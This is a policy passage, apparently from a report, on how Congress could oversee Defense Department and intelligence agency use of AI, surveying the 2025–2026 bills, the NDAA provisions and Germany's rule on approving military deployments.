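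*Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) suggests general rules instead of a vote on each system. Congress could bar contractors from supplying AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or require the Defense Department to certify that it isn't using AI for either purpose. Career officials would warn Congress about new problems. General rules would be faster than separate votes, but the department would be certifying its own conduct, and the career workforce responsible for the warnings is shrinking.

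A Congress loyal to the president might approve whatever he asked for. The Senate filibuster offers some protection. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome it, so the president's party would usually need support from the opposition. The filibuster also makes deadlock more likely.

Germany's rule on military deployments shows how advance approval works when the government normally has a majority. The government needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces into operations abroad, and its request must state the mission, area, maximum number of troops, duration and cost. In an emergency, it can act first and ask afterwards. The Bundestag has approved nearly every request. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops to fight terrorism after September 11 with a vote of confidence, and won by 336 to 326. The requirement still gives the opposition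 written limits to hold the government to, and a new debate whenever a mandate expires.

### Bills in 2025 and 2026

No bill from these two years appears to require a separate law for each AI deployment or to give committees direct access to logs. Some bills contain parts of these ideas.

The AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, has a default ban like O'Keefe's. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, according to Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). But the defense secretary, not Congress, would grant exceptions to the weapons ban, for up to a year at a time. Under the bill text released by Slotkin (2026), the secretary would have to certify that the system makes errors no more often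 than trained people doing the same job, and notify Congress within five days.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a different set of rules into its defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that military systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and that the Pentagon would track failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Requiring targeting records wouldn't in itself give a committee access to them, but it would ensure that they existed for a committee to subpoena.

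The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed it, while the Senate version had cleared only its committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November Tiahrt was still urging Congress to finish the bill (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 comes closest to advance reporting. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the director of national intelligence would have to report novel uses of AI to the intelligence committees before agencies deployed them. Each report would cover risks, safeguards and future testing, according to the Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The requirement would cover agencies that the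 public inventories leave out, but agencies wouldn't need the committees' consent. The committee approved the bill 14–3 in May, and it was awaiting action by the full Senate in August.

The House Intelligence Committee's version, which the committee approved in the summer, would strengthen an existing inspector general instead of creating one for AI. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that it would give the intelligence inspector general the same law-enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have.

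Congress has already enacted some narrower duties in the 2026 defence act, which the president signed on December 18, 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its rules on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The paper suggests also requiring notice when a waiver runs longer than expected.

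The act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only those with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users.

The same act shows how Congress can use money to get evidence. It withheld part of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its boat strikes in the Caribbean, according to USVI News. A future spending or defence act could withhold money until an agency hands over the logs of a named AI system.
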